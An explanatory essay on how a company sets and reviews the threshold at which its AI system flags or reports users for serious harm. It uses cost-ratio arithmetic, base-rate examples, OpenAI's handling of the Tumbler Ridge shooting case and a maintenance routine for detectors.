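The construction study found an average of about 13 appeal decisions a year, while a model can judge thousands of reports in a day. With so many reports, Kaplow's reasoning favours settling common situations in advance, such as how to count nights spent in hospital for observation. The main benefit is fewer wrong or inconsistent verdicts, since each verdict costs the company very little to produce. A standard is still better for rare kinds of harm, because the company might otherwise write hundreds of detailed rules that it never uses.

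A court normally decides a case once, on the facts the parties bring to it, but a tester can change the facts and put each version to a model hundreds of times. For example, a tester could present *Lachaux* as it happened and then with a tenth of the readers, whereas Warby could not have judged the second version without remembering the first. The courts took four years and two appeals to settle whether "serious harm" depended on the words or on their effects. A tester could find out in an afternoon which of the two a model relies on, by separately varying the gravity of the accusation and the number of people who believed it.

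## Setting and reviewing the threshold in a deployed system

The health chatbot company has found that its experts' threshold is at level 5.0 of the ladder and its model's is at 5.8, so the model is more lenient. The right level for the company to act on may not be 5.0, because it depends on what the company does when the model answers "serious" and on how much damage each kind of mistake causes.

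A deployed system also has to deal with harm that hasn't happened yet, so it needs one threshold for how severe a harm must be and another for how likely it must be. A rule such as "report any credible risk of serious harm" contains both, but the words that set them, "credible" and "serious", are vague.

### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability of serious harm. Acting when there was no danger has a cost, C(false alarm), and failing to act when there was has another, C(miss). On average, acting is better when

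p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%.

This version of the rule assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If it works only half the time, acting saves only half the cost of a miss, and the 5% cutoff rises to about 9.5%. The cutoff therefore differs from one action to another. In this invented example, a patient reports worrying symptoms after following the chatbot's advice, and the harm would cost 1,000 units if nobody acted:

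| Action | Cost if there was no danger | Share of the harm it prevents | Cutoff compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a warning | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Have a nurse phone | 10 | 50% | 2% |
| Send an ambulance | 200 | 80% | 20% |

Sending an ambulance is better than doing nothing when the probability of serious harm is above 20%, but it is better than making a phone call only when that probability is above about 39%. A company that can only send an ambulance or do nothing will make worse decisions than one that also has a less drastic option, such as a phone call.

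No experiment can determine how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm, because that is a value judgment, and the two errors often affect different people. One way to get a figure is to ask the policy team how many needless ambulance calls it would accept to prevent one serious injury. If the answer is 19, the cutoff is 5%. The team should write down its answer so that other people can dispute it.

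The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If only 1% of the cases that a model rates at 5% turn out to be serious, a company that acts on them will raise 99 false alarms for every real case. In effect, it will treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, whatever ratio it chose.

### When serious harm is rare

A detector that looks accurate in a test can perform badly when almost every conversation is harmless. If 100 out of a million conversations involve a real danger of serious harm, a detector with 90% sensitivity catches 90 of them. With 99% specificity, it also wrongly flags about 10,000 of the other 999,900, so fewer than one in 100 of its flags is correct.

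A flag from this detector therefore means a probability of about 0.9%, well below the 5% cutoff. If a miss costs 19 units and a false alarm costs one, acting on every flag is much worse than having no detector:

| Policy | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Act on every flag | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 10,189 |
| Act if a human reviewer confirms the flag | 81 | 19 | 100 | 461 |

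The last row assumes that reviewers are as accurate as the detector and that their errors are independent of the detector's. This is optimistic, since a well-written murder story could fool both. The row also leaves out the cost of about 10,000 reviews, which are worth doing only if each costs less than about a seventh as much as a false alarm.

Both of the detector's error rates are hard to measure when dangerous conversations are this rare. A tester who runs 1,000 harmless conversations and sees no false alarms can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms per million. Misses are even harder to find. The detector leaves about 990,000 conversations unflagged, and ten of them are dangerous. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of the unflagged conversations, they have only a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one. Reading the conversations that scored just below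 the cutoff should find more, but it won't find dangerous conversations that the detector scored as entirely harmless.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), an automated system flagged the posts and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders declined, and OpenAI banned the account.

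On 10 February 2026, the same user, by then 18, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge and died at the scene. Eight victims died and 27 people were hurt, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack.

Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral to the police, but had not found planning that met the threshold for a referral. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when violence is close. She wrote that the company would refer the account under the new criteria.

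OpenAI repeated the new position that April, in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context. They escalate those that suggest serious harm to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company has described its threshold for telling the police in three ways:

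| Description | What reviewers have to find |
|---|---|
| Spokeswoman, on the 2025 decision | A "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" |
| O'Leary, on the same decision | "Credible and imminent planning" |
| April 2026 statement | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't stated a target, means and timing |

Planning is a narrower test than risk, since someone can be dangerous without revealing a plan. The April wording also drops "serious physical", which may only be an abbreviation but, taken literally, lowers the severity threshold. All three descriptions keep the main words, "credible" and "imminent", yet OpenAI has reversed its verdict on the same account. The reversal came from a change in the guidance on how to apply those words, which anyone tracking only the headline rule would have missed.

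O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have loosened the criteria before the shooting. If it did, rechecking the accounts it had banned but not referred to the police might have brought this one to their attention in time.

The courts are now examining the decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, AFP reported in *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. In December, a judge ordered the conversations made public, The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The magazine Mother Jones had already published an account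 of the chats without disclosing its sources. The court records should let outsiders compare the conversations with the criteria for the first time.

### What one case can show

The automated system flagged the account. If there was a mistake, the people who then applied a threshold made it, so a more consistent model would not have changed the outcome. The employees' disagreement suggests that the case was borderline under the rule, given what they knew then, although the published accounts don't show how many of the dozen wanted to call the police.

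Everyone who judges the decision now knows the outcome. Suppose reviewers see 100 accounts like this one, each with a 1% chance of leading to an attack. If they refer none, they should expect one attack, and the warning signs in that account will look obvious afterwards. Whether they were wrong depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a needless referral, and on whether 1% was a fair estimate. O'Leary also knew the outcome when she wrote, after the shooting, that OpenAI would now refer the account. A fairer test would mix the chats with similar ones that led to no attack and give them all to reviewers who don't recognise the case.

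The case also doesn't show how often such errors happen. Estimating that would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI chose not to refer, and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. OpenAI has published neither number. It said it made over 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure, no number of conversations and no count of arrests. Even a clear rise in referrals could come from a lower threshold, better detection or more users. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing these figures.

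It is also unclear what a referral would have achieved. The local police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A warning from OpenAI might have led them to do more, or they might have treated it as another report about someone they already knew about.

### Reasons for a high bar

Even after eight deaths, whether OpenAI should report every user who might be dangerous depends on how much harm a false alarm does. By the rule above, a cutoff of 1% or lower looks reasonable if a false alarm leads only to an awkward visit from the police. But a false alarm can do much more harm than that, since a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement causes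 to people and their families.

A low threshold also reduces privacy for people whom the company never reports. In the example above, reviewers would read the private conversations of about 10,000 harmless people to find 90 dangerous ones. If users know this, some may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people whom it might have persuaded to get help. Nobody has measured this effect, but it is a reason against setting the threshold low.

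Rijo describes a Brazilian case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, and the man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have led to the detention of an innocent man.

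Cases like this also make it hard to learn from referrals. When the police step in and no attack follows, the company can't easily tell whether it prevented one or raised a false alarm. It would tend to raise the threshold if it counted all such cases as false alarms, and lower it if it counted them all as successes.

The arguments about privacy and false reports are strongest against calling the police. They are weaker against milder steps, so those can have lower thresholds. OpenAI has added some of these milder steps. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. But a company that shuts out a dangerous user can also lose track of them. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's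 name became public.

### Risk that builds up over several conversations

A system that judges each message separately can miss a danger that is clear from the whole history. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and a user sends five messages, each four times as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. One of these messages raises the probability only to 0.04%, but all five multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and raise the probability to 9.3%. A system with a 5% cutoff would therefore act only if it considered the messages together.

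The multiplication is valid only if each message adds new evidence. A system that counts five questions about the same scene in a novel as five pieces of evidence will wrongly flag many novelists, because those questions are closer to one piece than to five.

OpenAI had earlier acknowledged, according to Gizmodo, that its models' safety performance can get worse in long conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes an approach to this problem in which a model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can then take these into account in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others.

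The company reported these improvements in how often its models gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, which makes the gains hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of cases or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI designed difficult conversations for the tests, which measured ChatGPT's replies, not whether the company's monitoring would flag the user. The tests therefore don't show whether summaries would help reviewers decide when to call the police.

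The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect every later conversation that uses it. If a summary records a line from a user's short story as a real threat, the user's next harmless question about knives may seem threatening.

Longer histories also give a detector more chances to be wrong. If each conversation has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless user with 50 conversations has a 39% chance of at least one. Testers should measure error rates for the unit the company acts on. If it bans accounts, they need to test the detector on whole account histories, including harmless ones that contain crime fiction, news and military history.

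### A maintenance routine

A threshold that was right at launch can shift when the company changes the model or the policy, or when users change their behaviour. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated detectors. A small company can do the same with a log, a fixed test set, a way to appeal and a rule for deciding what to revise.

The log records every borderline case that people have decided. Each entry should give the facts known at the time, each reviewer's verdict and estimate of how likely the harm was, the deciding reason, and the versions of the model and policy. Reviewers should write the entry before they know the outcome, since their memory of how likely the harm seemed won't be reliable afterwards. The log will contain sensitive material, so the company should remove names where it can and set a date for deleting the entries.

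**The fixed test set** combines graded cases near the threshold, clear cases at both ends and a large sample of ordinary traffic. The company should rerun it whenever the model or the policy changes. OpenAI replaced its usage policies on 20 November 2026, for example, and a revision like that calls for a rerun even if the model stays the same. A small edit to a policy that a classifier reads at run time, such as the teen safety rules in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), also calls for a rerun.

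The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose two runs of the old model disagree on eight of 200 cases, and the new model disagrees with the old one on 28. If 24 of the 28 changed from "serious" to "not serious", the threshold has risen, which a refitted curve should confirm. If 14 changed each way, the new model is probably noisier or ranks the cases differently. The company also has to recheck calibration, because a score of 5% from the new model may not mean the same as 5% from the old one. It can put new cases in a separate set so that results on the original set stay comparable.

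Appeals bring in facts that the first reviewer lacked. OpenAI lets users appeal against bans, but nearly all appeals allege false alarms, since people harmed by a missed case rarely know about the decision. If appeals are the only feedback, almost every correction will make the system more lenient, and the threshold will gradually rise. To balance this, the company can have a second panel review a sample of cases from just below the cutoff, and let any outvoted reviewer send a case to that panel.

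**The rule for revisions** should stop the company from rewriting its standard after every upsetting case, and from patching verdicts one by one when the standard is at fault:

| What the review finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| A fact was wrong or missing | The verdict |
| The facts were right, but the reviewer or model misapplied the standard | The verdict, with a new worked example if it keeps happening |
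| Everyone applied the standard correctly, and the result is still unacceptable | The standard |
| The verdict on severity was right, but the cutoff reflects the wrong costs | The cutoff |
| Informed reviewers still disagree | Neither; apply the default and log the case |

OpenAI's account of the Tumbler Ridge case fits the third row, because OpenAI says the reviewers did not find what the criteria required, and it then changed the criteria. The employees who wanted to call the police may have believed the case met the existing criteria, which would put it in the second row.

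A bad outcome alone doesn't show that the cutoff was wrong. If reviewers decline to act on 300 cases and estimate a 1% chance of serious harm in each, about three should end badly even if the estimates are right. Nine would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low, since accurate estimates would lead to nine or more only about 0.4% of the time. The company can decide in advance what will trigger a review. For example, it could review the standard whenever three logged disputes in a quarter depend on the same unclear phrase.

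Whenever the company lowers a threshold, it should also decide recent cases in the log again under the new standard, starting with those where there is still time to prevent the harm.
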